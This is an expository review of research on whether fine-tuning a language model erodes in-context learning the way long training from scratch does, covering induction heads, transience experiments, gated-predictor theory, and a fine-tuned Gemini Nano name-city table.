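# Does fine-tuning erode in-context learning the same way long training from scratch does?

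## In-context learning, in-weights learning and what counts as the same loss

In-context learning (ICL) is the ability of a neural network to learn from examples or statements in its prompt without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers have seen networks lose this ability in two different settings. Small networks trained from scratch on artificial data can acquire ICL and then lose it later in the same run, an effect called transience. Large language models have the ability after their initial training, but often get worse at it after further training on a narrower task. Whether this is one process or two is an open question. Few papers address it directly, so the two opposing views described below are reconstructed from papers that mostly study one setting or the other.

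Nearly all the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It processes the sequence in layers, and within each layer, units called attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head forms a query, compares it with a key from every position so far, and copies information (the value) mostly from the positions whose keys match best. The query-key weights therefore determine which positions a head copies from, and the value weights determine what it copies.

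Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model's weights are adjusted on a huge body of general text to make the actual next token more probable. Training lowers the loss, which measures how badly the predictions miss. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, more specialized dataset. In zero-shot fine-tuning, the prompts contain only a question and the answer the model should give, with no worked examples. Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, explain that this is attractive because a model that can do the task without examples needs shorter prompts and costs less to run. In their simplified setting, the zero-shot loss is the average of (ŷ(x) − y)², where y is the right answer and ŷ(x) is the model's prediction from the input x alone. Since this loss doesn't involve examples, minimizing it doesn't directly train the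 model to use them.

### Two ways to know where Cxx1h lives

Suppose a model has to name the city where someone called Cxx1h lives. The name is gibberish, so the model cannot have learned the answer in pretraining. If the prompt says that Cxx1h lives in Lkkl and the model answers "Lkkl", it has used in-context learning (ICL), and it cannot answer once that statement is removed. Alternatively, the model can be trained on the bare question with the answer Lkkl until its weights store the association. It can then answer without help from the prompt, which is in-weights learning (IWL). These names come from *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model, on eight such pairs, half of them invented and half with real names and cities.

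In-context learning and in-weights learning (IWL) are harder to separate than the example suggests. A model that reads Lkkl off the prompt still relies on its weights for what "lives in" means. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) note this dependence in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, and also that behaviour resembling IWL may involve naive copying from the context.

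The term ICL also has two meanings. Many authors use it for few-shot learning, where the prompt demonstrates a task with a few examples. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The two measures can disagree. When Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled parts of 12 language models in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, the parts that mattered most for few-shot accuracy had little influence on the token measure. Here ICL means few-shot learning, but also includes learning from plain statements such as the one about Cxx1h.

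### Induction heads

The induction head is the best-understood candidate for the mechanism behind ICL. Given a sequence of the form A B … A, it predicts B. Suppose a prompt contains "Cxx1h Lkkl" and later "Cxx1h" again, with each name a single token. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about Cxx1h into the position of Lkkl, so that this position now records which token came before it. In a later layer, the induction head at the second Cxx1h attends to the position with that record, which holds Lkkl, and raises Lkkl's probability as the next token. The mechanism needs two layers because B and the second A share no information at the start, according to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025). The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training.

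Olsson and colleagues proposed that a looser version of this circuit, which matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, performs most ICL in large models. They had causal evidence for small attention-only transformers but mainly correlational evidence for large models, where later work has weakened their case. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads, which encode the task shown in the examples as a compact internal signal. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while keeping the strongest function vector heads intact hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. The two types are related, though, because many function vector heads started out as induction heads during training.

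In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model while leaving out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than that of a normally trained control. On 34 few-shot tasks that call for new answers, such as naming a country's capital, it scored 19.5% against the control's 20.6%, and it scored higher, 22.1% to 15.1%, once the researchers removed examples that shared the correct answer. Damage to induction heads could therefore explain a loss of ICL in a two-layer network but rather little of the loss in a large language model.

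### The conflict test and the new-task test

If a model has memorized that Cxx1h lives in Lkkl and the prompt repeats the fact, a correct answer could come from either the prompt or the weights. A conflict test distinguishes the two by stating something different in the prompt, for instance that Cxx1h lives in Kjheergg. The model is following the prompt if it answers "Kjheergg" and using its weights if it answers "Lkkl". A new-task test uses the prompt to teach a mapping that the model never trained on, such as labelling good film reviews "foo" and bad ones "bar", so the model has no memorized answer to give.

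Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) built both tests for a two-layer transformer that classified handwritten characters, in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. Each prompt showed two labelled characters and then a query character to label. For the conflict test, they swapped the two labels. A score of 1 means the network always used the label given in the prompt, and 0 means it always used the one learned in training. For the new-task test, they replaced the familiar labels with two new labels, 0 and 1, so chance accuracy was 50%.

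A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) compared Google's PaLM with Flan-PaLM, the same model after fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions. Flan-PaLM did better with arbitrary labels, leading by 9.6% at the smallest size, 8 billion parameters. The researchers then reversed all the labels in the prompt, so that "positive" marked negative reviews and so on, but still scored answers against the true labels. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, which means it was mostly following the prompt. Flan-PaLM did not follow the reversed labels more often than random guessing would at any size. Fine-tuning had made the model better at learning a new mapping but worse at using one that contradicted the word meanings it had already learned. The tuning data included worked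 examples, so this was not zero-shot fine-tuning.

Whether fine-tuning weakens or strengthens in-context learning depends on the data. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), fine-tuning on tasks whose labels were arbitrary symbols restored models' ability to follow reversed labels, even though the tuning data contained none.

A conflict test measures which source the network follows when the two disagree, so an ability can still be present even if the network doesn't rely on it in the test. In the character-labelling network, the conflict score fell between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, while ICL and the competing ability were both present.

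A model could also pass a conflict test by copying. The Kjheergg prompt, for example, contains only one city, so repeating that city would be enough. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a task where copying gives the wrong answer. Each prompt defined endings for made-up words (one ending for "big", another for "many", and so on), showed three of four combinations and left the fourth for the model to complete. Six of 17 language models strongly preferred the ending copied from the nearest example. One was the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, while a Qwen model about a seventh of its size got the combination right. *Contrast Matters* (2026), which fine-tuned models on prompts that contain examples, therefore scores copying separately from ICL and IWL.

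Conflict tests also differ in a way that matters for comparing small networks with language models. After ICL had faded, the character-labelling network picked, from the labels in the prompt, the one that its weights associated with the query. Singh and colleagues call this strategy context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). Their swapped-label prompt still contains the memorized label, attached to the wrong character. The Kjheergg prompt does not contain Lkkl, so a model limited to CIWL would have nothing to pick out. Failures on the two tests could therefore look alike but have different causes.

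### Four senses of "the same"

Two losses of ICL could be the same in their outward pattern, in the principle that selects one solution over another, in the data that cause them, or in the changes they make inside the network. Evidence that they match in one of these ways is often weak evidence that they match in the others.

The easiest outward similarity to establish is that ICL scores fall while the training loss keeps improving. Even this match is partial. In transience, ICL rises and then falls within one run on unchanged data. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has the ability and then changes the data, so only the fall can be compared.

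As for the principle of selection, the usual candidate is that the solution with lower loss wins. Chan and colleagues made this precise with a model that blends two predictors:

f = α·g + (1 − α)·h

Here g predicts from the weights, h predicts from the labels in the context, and α sets the mix. In the idealized version, α is 1 wherever g has the lower expected error (or ties) and 0 otherwise. With few training examples, g does badly. Its excess error shrinks roughly as (log N)/N, where N is the number of times the input has come up in training, while h keeps a minimum error whenever the context includes irrelevant examples, so with enough repetition g becomes more accurate than h.

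Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) complicate this rule in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They argue that the solution training favors depends on complexity as well as loss, which would explain why a simpler solution that generalizes can come first and a memorizing one later. In Chan and colleagues' model, α can also take a different value for every prompt, so a network that followed the rule perfectly could answer from its weights when the prompt has no examples and from the context when it has some. Fine-tuning that lowers loss on zero-shot prompts would therefore make ICL worse only if the preference for memorized answers carried over to few-shot prompts.

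The data conditions differ more clearly. In the 2023 experiments of Singh and colleagues, every character kept the same label throughout training (fixed-label data), so the network could memorize the labels. Every training sequence was also bursty, meaning that its context contained labelled examples of the query's class. Of the eight character-label pairs in the context, three came from that class and three from a distractor class. The network could solve every training sequence either by memorizing labels or by reading them from the context, and ICL still faded. Zero-shot fine-tuning leaves only memorization, because the prompts contain no examples. A closer match would be fine-tuning on prompts that include relevant examples and in which the same query always has the same answer.

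The strictest standard requires the same change inside the network, meaning that the same kinds of attention head change in the same way, or at least that the corresponding weights (query-key or value) change. The outward pattern can occur without this internal match. Chan and colleagues saw ICL emerge and fade in a broadly similar way in a small recurrent network, which has no attention heads. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), transformers pretrained on an artificial grammar were fine-tuned on data that lacked certain rules. They quickly stopped producing sequences with those rules, but for much longer they could still interpret the rules in a prompt and use them for prediction.

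Internal measurements can mislead in the opposite direction, because attention can respond to examples without the model using them. He and Hu (2026), in *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with an added reward for attending differently to correctly and incorrectly labelled examples. Their measure of that difference rose from 0.516 to 1.413, just below its maximum of √2. Yet the model gained nothing from having correct examples on a question-answering test (the difference in accuracy was −0.010), though it still clearly benefited on an easier test with two arbitrary labels.

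### The competition view and the side-effect view

Both views accept that few-shot accuracy can fall after fine-tuning. They part over the cause.

On the competition view, fine-tuning weakens ICL because a memorized solution gradually replaces it, as in training from scratch. The weights come to store answers that fit the training data at least as well as those the model gets by reading the prompt, and the model increasingly relies on the stored answers. Chan and colleagues come closest to stating this view explicitly.

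On the side-effect view, fitting the new data during fine-tuning happens to change weights or behaviors that ICL depends on, whether or not memorized answers displace it. The damage could therefore occur where there is little to memorize, and updating different weights could avoid it. Most of the mathematical basis for this view comes from Lee and colleagues.

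## How in-context learning fades in transformers trained from scratch

The competition view is based on studies of small transformers trained from scratch, especially a 2023 experiment in which Singh and colleagues saw ICL disappear from a network while its training loss was still falling. They took the task from Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), who investigated which features of language make ICL appear without anyone training for it in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*.

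### The character-labelling experiment

The images come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 different people. Singh and colleagues used 1,600 of these characters as classes, each with a number as its label that stayed fixed throughout training. A training sequence contains eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image, the query, whose label the network has to predict. Three of the eight images come from the query's class and three from a distractor class, so the network can't succeed by repeating the most common label.

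The transformer had 12 layers and a width of 64, so it represented each position in the sequence as a list of 64 numbers. A ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, converted each drawing into such a list and was trained together with the transformer. Each training step used 32 sequences, so the longest runs, at 50 million steps, used 1.6 billion sequences. In a run of that length, each class would have been the query about a million times. Whole sequences almost never repeated, because more than 10²⁷ different ones were possible. The network could therefore memorize each character's label, but not the sequences themselves.

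Two evaluators, sets of test sequences unlike those in training, measured the network's abilities. The ICL evaluator is a new-task test with four images from each of two classes, randomly labelled 0 and 1, so chance accuracy is 50%. The IWL evaluator keeps the training labels but leaves the query's class out of the context, so the network has to answer from its weights. Chance accuracy there is about 1 in 1,600.

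ICL accuracy rose to a peak and then faded. IWL accuracy rose slowly and the training loss kept falling, so the loss curve did not show that ICL was disappearing. A second run from a different random starting point behaved the same way. In 2022, Chan and colleagues had stopped at 500,000 steps, one hundredth as long as the longest later runs. In this setting, ICL had not yet peaked by then, and it looked permanent.

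"ICL gives way to IWL" is only a loose description of the change, because the two evaluators leave some doubt about what replaced ICL. The network labelled its training sequences perfectly while its IWL score was still low. The correct label had always appeared in the context during training, but it did not in the IWL evaluator. Singh and colleagues therefore tried a version of the evaluator that included the correct label in the context but paired it with the wrong image. Accuracy started to rise sooner, which suggests that the network was partly using the prompt as a list of possible answers. The 2025 follow-up identified this mixed strategy, CIWL, in a two-layer network.

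The timing also looked different in a conflict test, where the researchers swapped the two labels in the context, using shorter runs with a pretrained image encoder. Networks trained on 1,600 classes never followed the swapped labels more than half the time. Networks trained on 12,800 classes did for a while, then followed them less often. The ordinary ICL score did not decline over the same period. As in the two-layer network, the shift towards memorized labels came before the loss of the ability to use new ones.

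### ICL was enough to solve the task

ICL faded in the main experiment even though every sequence was bursty, which meant that a network that had memorized nothing could have been right every time by copying the label of a matching image.

In-context learning (ICL) stayed useful until the end of training, so its loss can't be explained by the training data making it useless. Training must have favored another solution that also worked. The comparison with fine-tuning depends on this distinction.

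In 2022, Chan and colleagues varied the share of bursty sequences and filled the others with randomly chosen images, so the context usually held no match for the query. A network that relied on ICL alone would keep getting such sequences wrong, because only memorized labels help with them. As one would expect, ICL rose and then fell within 500,000 steps in some of these runs. The larger the bursty share, the higher ICL climbed and the more slowly it declined.

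Zero-shot fine-tuning looks more like the non-bursty sequences than like the main experiment. The 2023 result shows that memorization can displace ICL even when ICL works, but it doesn't establish whether memorization also causes ICL to fade when the training prompts contain nothing to learn from in context. ICL also doesn't always fade when it is sufficient for the task. Some small networks have kept it when the context was always relevant.

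### What speeds up or slows down the decline

When Singh and colleagues raised the number of classes to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the characters, ICL peaked higher and declined more gradually. This is probably because each class then appears less often, so the model takes longer to memorize its label. In the 2022 experiments, ICL was also stronger when each class had several possible labels, with only one used within any sequence.

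Increasing the variation within classes, from 10 to 15 to 20 images per class, raised the peak of in-context learning but made the decline steeper. To compare the effect of more classes with that of more images per class, the researchers held the total at 256,000 images and split them into either 12,800 classes of 20 or 1,600 classes of 160. The version with more classes had a higher peak and a slower decline.

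Real data are also uneven, often with a few common classes and many rare ones. In a Zipfian distribution, the frequency of the class at rank x is proportional to 1/x^α. At α = 0 all classes are equally common, and natural languages are close to α = 1. Chan and colleagues found that at α = 1, networks were good at ICL and had also memorized the ten most common classes. The networks never memorized the rare classes, which presumably kept ICL useful. But these scores were averages over steps 400,000 to 500,000. In the longer runs of 2023, α = 1 greatly delayed the peak in ICL, and a slow decline followed. At α = 2, ICL never appeared. The apparent coexistence of ICL and IWL at α = 1 may therefore have been an early stage in which IWL was slowly replacing ICL.

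To get closer to language, Singh and colleagues replaced the images with token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, from the LLaMA language models. They grouped similar tokens into 3,200 classes of five. ICL did not emerge from every random starting point, but wherever it did, it later faded, and faster than with images. The task was still to attach arbitrary labels to items, so the setup was only slightly closer to ordinary text.

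Making the network deeper had no consistent effect. An 18-layer network peaked lower than the 12-layer one, and the declines were about equally steep. In *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found stronger ICL and weaker IWL with 12 layers than with 4. But the checkpoints they analysed ran only to 100,000 steps, so their result is better evidence of how strongly ICL emerges than of whether it lasts.

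The most effective remedy was L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights by adding the sum of the squared weights, times a chosen strength, to the loss. As the strength increased, ICL declined less until it no longer faded during the run, and IWL rose and fell instead. Above a strength of 0.0001, ICL faded again and IWL never developed. Singh and colleagues concluded that ICL needs smaller weights than memorizing does. Even at the best setting, however, the regularized networks had little or no IWL.

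### Competition for capacity

A network may be unable to keep both abilities because they compete for space in the residual stream, the list of numbers at each position that a transformer's layers read from and add to. With only 64 numbers available, the mechanisms for ICL and IWL might interfere with each other. Singh and colleagues tested this explanation most thoroughly.

If so, wider networks should lose ICL more slowly, and they did. To check whether wider networks were just better at ICL, the researchers trained some networks on sequences that only ICL could solve and others on sequences that only IWL could solve. Extra width consistently improved IWL but not ICL, so they attributed the slower decline to reduced interference. The control makes the result more striking, because better IWL might have been expected to replace ICL faster.

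They also applied weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights during training, to one part of the network at a time. ICL still faded when weight decay acted only on the attention layers. It held up better when weight decay acted on the image embedder or on the MLP layers, which process each position separately and are where earlier research had located stored facts. Because the embedder and MLP layers can store labels, this is good evidence that the growth of memorization contributes to the fading. It is weaker evidence that memorization and ICL compete for space in the network, because weight decay on the MLP layers would also protect ICL if it merely slowed memorization.

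Chen and colleagues showed that the location of the extra capacity matters. They widened the image embedder from 64 to 512 but compressed its output back to 64 numbers before it reached the transformer. ICL almost vanished and IWL improved substantially. They attribute this to one representation having to carry both the identity of the query character and the information about it from the context. The internal representations of the query clustered by character in networks that were good at IWL, and separated according to the labels in the context in networks that were good at ICL. They then built a modified network with separate pathways for the context and the query, and it kept both abilities under the training conditions they tried. This tests interference more directly than widening the network does, although the new design could also have helped in other ways.

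Competition need not involve shared space at all. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, studied a simplified network in which attention performs ICL, an MLP performs IWL, and the two outputs are added together. The parts share nothing, but each affects how much error is left for the other to correct. Once the network has acquired ICL, its loss is approximately

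c·e^(−w) + λw²/2

Here w is the strength of the attention output, c measures how much the MLP has yet to memorize, and λ is the strength of an L2 penalty on w. At first c is large, so a large w lowers the prediction loss by more than it raises the penalty. As the MLP memorizes more labels, c shrinks, the penalty dominates and w falls towards zero, so ICL fades.

This mechanism requires the penalty, since w keeps growing and ICL persists when λ = 0. In the one-layer transformer that the simplified network imitates, ICL likewise faded only when attention was regularized more heavily than the MLP. The mechanism can't fully explain the character-labelling network, which lost ICL with no regularization and kept it with a moderate amount. Nguyen and Reddy call the earlier regularization results "puzzling" and suggest that a single penalty on the whole network affects its parts in ways that are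 hard to separate.

### Imprecise matching

Competition explains why one ability might fade, but not why ICL is the one that does. Singh and colleagues suggested that attention cannot match images precisely enough. An attention head gives some weight to every position it can see, and the query and the matching images are different drawings of the same character, so a little of the wrong label gets mixed into the answer. The network can still be right every time, but greater confidence keeps lowering the training loss even after accuracy has reached 100%. Memorizing labels doesn't depend on finding a match, so it can achieve a lower loss in the long run.

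In 2023 this was a conjecture, because the researchers had shown that the network could memorize the labels but not that poor matching limited ICL. Stronger support came in 2025, when Singh and colleagues made the matching context images identical to the query and ICL persisted. Imprecise matching could also explain why ICL declined more steeply with more images per class, since more varied drawings are harder to match. It may account for part of the disagreement with Nguyen and Reddy, whose sequences always included an exact copy of the query item. Their network had no matching problem, so something else, such as a penalty, would have to make ICL fade.

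### A general solution gives way in linear regression

A similar rise and fall occurs in a task with no images or labels. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on prompts made of pairs (x, y). Each x is a list of eight numbers, and y = t·x plus some noise, where t is a hidden list of eight coefficients that stays the same within a prompt. To predict the next y, the network has to estimate t from the earlier pairs. Each value of t is a task, and the training prompts use a fixed set of M tasks.

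There are two ideal ways to do this. Ridge regression assumes that t could be almost anything, drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. It estimates

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X and y collect the pairs seen so far, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. This works for tasks the network has never met. The alternative, called dMMSE, assumes that t must be one of the M training tasks. It takes a weighted average of them, in which task m has a weight proportional to

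exp(−Σ(y_j − t_m·x_j)² / 2σ²)

so tasks that fit the pairs well count for most. This gives the lowest possible error on the training tasks, but it pulls the answer to a new task towards the tasks it knows.

Both methods use the prompt. The network gradually loses the ability to learn new tasks from it, but still uses it to recognize old ones. In this respect dMMSE is closer to CIWL than to pure IWL. The regression task also differs from character labelling in that the general solution is never quite the best one for a finite set of training tasks, so it is less surprising that this solution is eventually replaced than that it appears at all.

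With very few tasks, the networks went straight to dMMSE. With 16 to 128 tasks, their error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as they specialized. With 128 tasks, this error was lowest at step 14,700 of 150,000. With 362 tasks or more, the networks reached ridge regression and stayed there. None of these runs used weight decay, so the fading did not depend on it here either.

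Carroll and colleagues explain the sequence as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They take it from singular learning theory, which describes Bayesian inference in models such as neural networks. After n samples, the cost of a solution is approximately

n·ℓ + λ·log n

where ℓ is its average loss and λ is now a measure of its complexity, the local learning coefficient. This is roughly the number of parameters that the solution really uses. Inference favors the solution with the lowest cost. Since n grows much faster than log n, complexity matters most early on and loss matters most later.

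Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorizing lowers the average loss by 0.01 but raises complexity by 10. The simpler solution remains better until 0.01·n exceeds 10·log n, at about n = 9,100 samples. Adding training tasks narrows the gap in loss and makes memorizing more complex, so the switch to memorizing comes later.

To test this, the researchers estimated the complexity of the trained networks by randomly disturbing their weights and measuring how much the loss rose. The complexity of the memorizing networks increased with the number of tasks and passed that of ridge regression around the point where transience began, as the explanation requires. Above 32 tasks, it unexpectedly levelled off. A bigger problem is that the formula describes Bayesian inference, whereas networks learn by gradient descent. Taken literally, the formula implies that memorization should always replace ridge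 regression eventually, but above the threshold it did not. Limited capacity, too little training and a loss of flexibility late in training could each explain this, and Carroll and colleagues could not determine which did.

Wurgaft and colleagues extended the same kind of trade-off into a model with three fitted parameters. It closely predicted transformers' outputs throughout training on regression, classification and estimating the mix of balls in an urn. It also predicted that the time before memorization takes over grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. This is consistent with the gentler decline in the character-labelling network when it had more classes to learn.

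*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) offers a more recent explanation that doesn't involve competing mechanisms. In this account, the general solution is a partly learned version of the memorizing solution, dMMSE. The paper studied regression with models whose internal features stay fixed, so that training only changes how the features are combined. These models can't build new circuits, but they too generalized first and memorized later. This happens because dMMSE can be written as a sum of simpler and more complicated polynomial terms, and the models learn the simpler ones first. The first term predicts from the average training task. The next important one multiplies each x in the prompt by its y, adds up the results and applies the total to the new x, which is already close to ridge regression. The remaining terms capture peculiarities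 of the training tasks, and learning them makes predictions worse on new tasks.

Turnbull and Simon checked whether this held for 12-layer transformers, which do learn their own features. They kept the number of training tasks at 256 but changed the tasks so that the kurtosis of their distribution (roughly, how often extreme values occur) was closer to a Gaussian's. Reducing the excess kurtosis delayed memorization, and when they removed it, the network kept generalizing for the whole run. The number of tasks may therefore matter mainly because a larger random sample is usually closer to Gaussian.

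If this is right, ICL can fade because the network keeps reducing its training loss, even without a separate memorizing mechanism to displace it. But the analysis covers only linear regression with Gaussian inputs. In the character-labelling task, weight decay on the MLP layers and separate pathways for context and query both helped preserve ICL. This result is easier to explain if memorized labels and ICL depend on partly different components.

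## The case that fine-tuning sets off the same competition

If in-context learning (ICL) fades in small networks because memorized answers come to fit the training data better, fine-tuning a language model on fixed answers might have the same effect. Chan and colleagues make the fullest case for this in the 2024 paper that introduced the gated model. They worked out when memorizing should replace ICL, tested the theory on small transformers, and then fine-tuned the language model Gemini Nano 1 on eight names and cities to look for the same shift.

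### A gate between two predictors

In the idealized version of the gated model, f = α·g + (1 − α)·h, the gate α selects the predictor with the lower expected loss on each prompt. The in-weights predictor g works like a lookup table whose separate entry for each query stores a probability for each of C possible labels. The in-context predictor h takes a weighted average of the labels of the L examples in the prompt, giving more weight to examples that resemble the query, much as an induction head would.

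The loss is the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the right label. The loss is near zero for a confident correct answer and 2.3 for an even guess among ten labels.

Each time a query comes up in training, g gains another observation for that entry in its table. One standard estimator gives label i the probability (Nᵢ + ½)/(N + C/2), where N counts the sightings of the query and Nᵢ counts those with label i. With ten labels, g starts at 10% for each. If the label is always the same, its probability rises to 25% after one sighting, 70% after ten and 96% after a hundred. The expected loss of g is approximately

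H + ((C − 1)/2)·(ln N)/N

where H is the loss that remains, however much data there is, because the labels themselves are slightly random.

Repetition doesn't help h in this way, because any irrelevant example in the prompt takes some share of the average. A constant B limits how sharply h can tell similar inputs from different ones, so an irrelevant example always gets at least e^(−2√B) times the weight of a perfect match. If k of the L examples have the wrong label, the loss of h can't fall below

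k(1 − Cε)/(k + (L − k)·e^(2√B)) + (C − 1)ε

where ε is a small probability that h reserves for every label.

### When memorizing overtakes the prompt

Chan and colleagues plotted these limits for prompts with eight examples (L = 8) and ten labels (C = 10), with ε = 0.001 and B = 1. The right label had a probability of 0.999, which makes H about 0.0101. With one irrelevant example in the prompt, the lowest possible loss for h is

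0.99/(1 + 7e²) + 0.009 ≈ 0.0278

and g reaches the same loss when

0.0101 + 4.5·(ln N)/N = 0.0278

This gives N ≈ 1,926, so ICL has the lower loss until the same query has come up about 1,900 times, and memorizing has the lower loss after that.

The figure is approximate because it uses only the leading term in g's loss, dropping smaller terms proportional to 1/N, and assumes that h does as well as it can. Chan and colleagues also give an upper limit for h's loss, which here is −ln(0.99 × 7/8 + 0.001) ≈ 0.142. If h did that badly, g would catch up after only about 176 sightings.

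The crossover also depends heavily on the settings. It comes at about 710 sightings with two irrelevant examples and at about 205 with four. Raising B from 1 to 4, which lets h match more precisely, delays it to more than 30,000. This agrees with Singh and colleagues' suggestion that ICL fades because attention matches images imprecisely.

If no example is irrelevant, h's lowest loss is 0.009, slightly below the 0.0101 that g approaches, so g never matches it. But that result depends on two small constants. If the labels had no randomness, g's loss would approach zero and memorizing would eventually do better. The theory therefore gives no firm prediction for tasks that both methods can solve almost perfectly, such as the character-labelling task of Singh and colleagues.

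A real network can't compare expected losses directly, because it has only its training data. Chan and colleagues show that a gate could still learn to choose well. In their procedure, g and h learn separately, and after each example α moves towards the predictor that did better on it. Over time, the average loss approaches that of the best fixed set of choices. The proof relies on separate updates for g, h and α, whereas a transformer adjusts all its weights together, so we need experiments to find out whether transformers behave similarly.

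### Tests on small transformers

In their first experiments, Chan and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer. The inputs were random points scattered around ten prototypes, one for each class. Five common classes made up 90% of the queries, and five rare classes made up the rest. Each prompt contained a single labelled example, which came from the same class as the query in 90% of prompts.

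For their conflict test, they shifted every label to the next class in its group. For comparison, they trained one network only on prompts with relevant examples and another only on prompts with irrelevant ones. The two networks' errors gave a rough idea of how well ICL and memorizing could each do.

When the training set was small, the main network followed the prompt. As the set grew from 64 examples to about a million, the memorizing network caught up with the ICL network and the main network stopped following the prompt. This happened at smaller set sizes for common classes, so at intermediate sizes the network answered from its weights for common classes and from the prompt for rare ones. The first layer attended mainly to the label in the prompt in a network trained on about a thousand examples, but mainly to the query in one trained on a million.

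Chan and colleagues also trained the gated model, using small neural networks for g and α. As g improved, α shifted towards g, as the theory predicts.

Most of these results compare finished networks that trained for the same number of steps on different amounts of data, whereas transience is a change within a single run. The researchers did follow single runs on Omniglot, with 20 common characters and 1,603 rare ones. ICL never appeared for the common characters, while for the rare ones it appeared early and then faded. Each common character had been the query about 200 times within roughly the first 200 steps, but each rare one took about 100,000 steps to reach that number. It makes sense that a network would have little use for ICL on the common characters, which it could memorize that quickly.

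One Omniglot result doesn't fit the idea of a gate that selects the predictor with the lower loss. With very noisy images, the memorizing network never did better than the ICL network, so such a gate should have kept using the prompt. But the main network lost ICL as the training set grew, which Chan and colleagues call the most surprising case.

### When in-context learning persisted

In the experiments with random points, ICL did not fade when Chan and colleagues raised the input noise from 0.2 to 0.4. At that level, the points from different classes overlapped enough that memorizing was less accurate than reading the prompt, even with the largest training set. Increasing the number of rare classes from 5 to 95 only delayed the fading of ICL.

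Label noise can favor either copying the label from the prompt or recalling the memorized one, depending on whether the prompt carries information that the weights can't store. Suppose there are two labels, each with a 10% chance of flipping. If the label in the prompt and the correct answer flip independently, copying is wrong 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, while the memorized label is wrong only 10% of the time. If they always flip together, copying is never wrong, and the memorized label is still wrong 10% of the time.

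Results are harder to explain when both methods could solve the task completely. Chan and colleagues trained networks for millions of steps on noiseless inputs, with a relevant example in every prompt. ICL persisted on the random points, where the prompt's only example was relevant. On Omniglot, where one of the two examples was relevant, it weakened after a few million steps but never disappeared. The theory would explain both results if copying was slightly better than memorizing on the random points and slightly worse on Omniglot. But the researchers couldn't measure which method was better, so these runs don't really test the theory.

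Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *Predictability Shapes Adaptation*, also found that ICL can persist on Omniglot. They gave each character one of two labels and varied how often the labels changed during training and how often the prompt showed the correct label. When labels never changed, networks usually came to rely on their weights, but if the prompt was also always correct, they could continue to rely mostly on the prompt. Those runs lasted 50,000 steps, or 6.4 million sequences, which may be too short to show ICL fading. In the 2022 Omniglot experiments, ICL looked permanent after 16 million sequences but later turned out to be temporary.

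The order can also reverse. Ku and colleagues found that networks with fewer characters to learn could rely on their weights first and on the prompt later. They argue that a network first adopts whichever strategy is easier to learn, even if the other eventually replaces it. Competition between ICL and in-weights learning (IWL) therefore doesn't always end with memorized answers. But a pretrained language model has already learned ICL, and a handful of fixed answers is easy to memorize.

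### Eight names and eight cities

Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions of the form "Where does Liz live? Only give the name of the city." Before fine-tuning, the model got none of them right. Afterwards, it gave the trained answer for all four real pairs of names and cities and for two of the four invented ones. It got the other two wrong, still answering Bratislava for Vzbiik and answering Milwaukee for Mmojkr.

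In the conflict test, where a false statement such as "Liz lives in Kjheergg" came before each question, the original model answered "Kjheergg" all eight times, with almost complete certainty. The fine-tuned model answered "Kjheergg" four times, the city it had memorized from the fine-tuning data twice, and a garbled string twice. The table lists the fine-tuned model's answers and the log-probabilities it gave to Kjheergg and to the memorized city. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, −0.7 is about 50% and −2.3 is about 10%.

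| Name | City in the fine-tuning data | Answer without the statement | Answer after "lives in Kjheergg" | Log-probability of Kjheergg | Log-probability of the fine-tuning city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cxx1h | Lkkl | Lkkl | Kxxh | −1.83 | −7.93 |
| Vzbiik | Plooqujhd | Bratislava | Kjheergg | −0.29 | −47.80 |
| Mmojkr | Nwops | Milwaukee | Kjheergg | −0.04 | −18.97 |
| Trrrrqe | Qtbnaaa | Qtbnaaa | Qtbnaaa | −21.69 | 0.00 |
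| Benjamin | Buenos Aires | Buenos Aires | Kjheergg | −0.04 | −25.91 |
| Liz | London | London | Kjheergg | −0.08 | −18.29 |
| Kaitlyn | Kingston | Kingston | Kingston | −2.47 | −0.12 |
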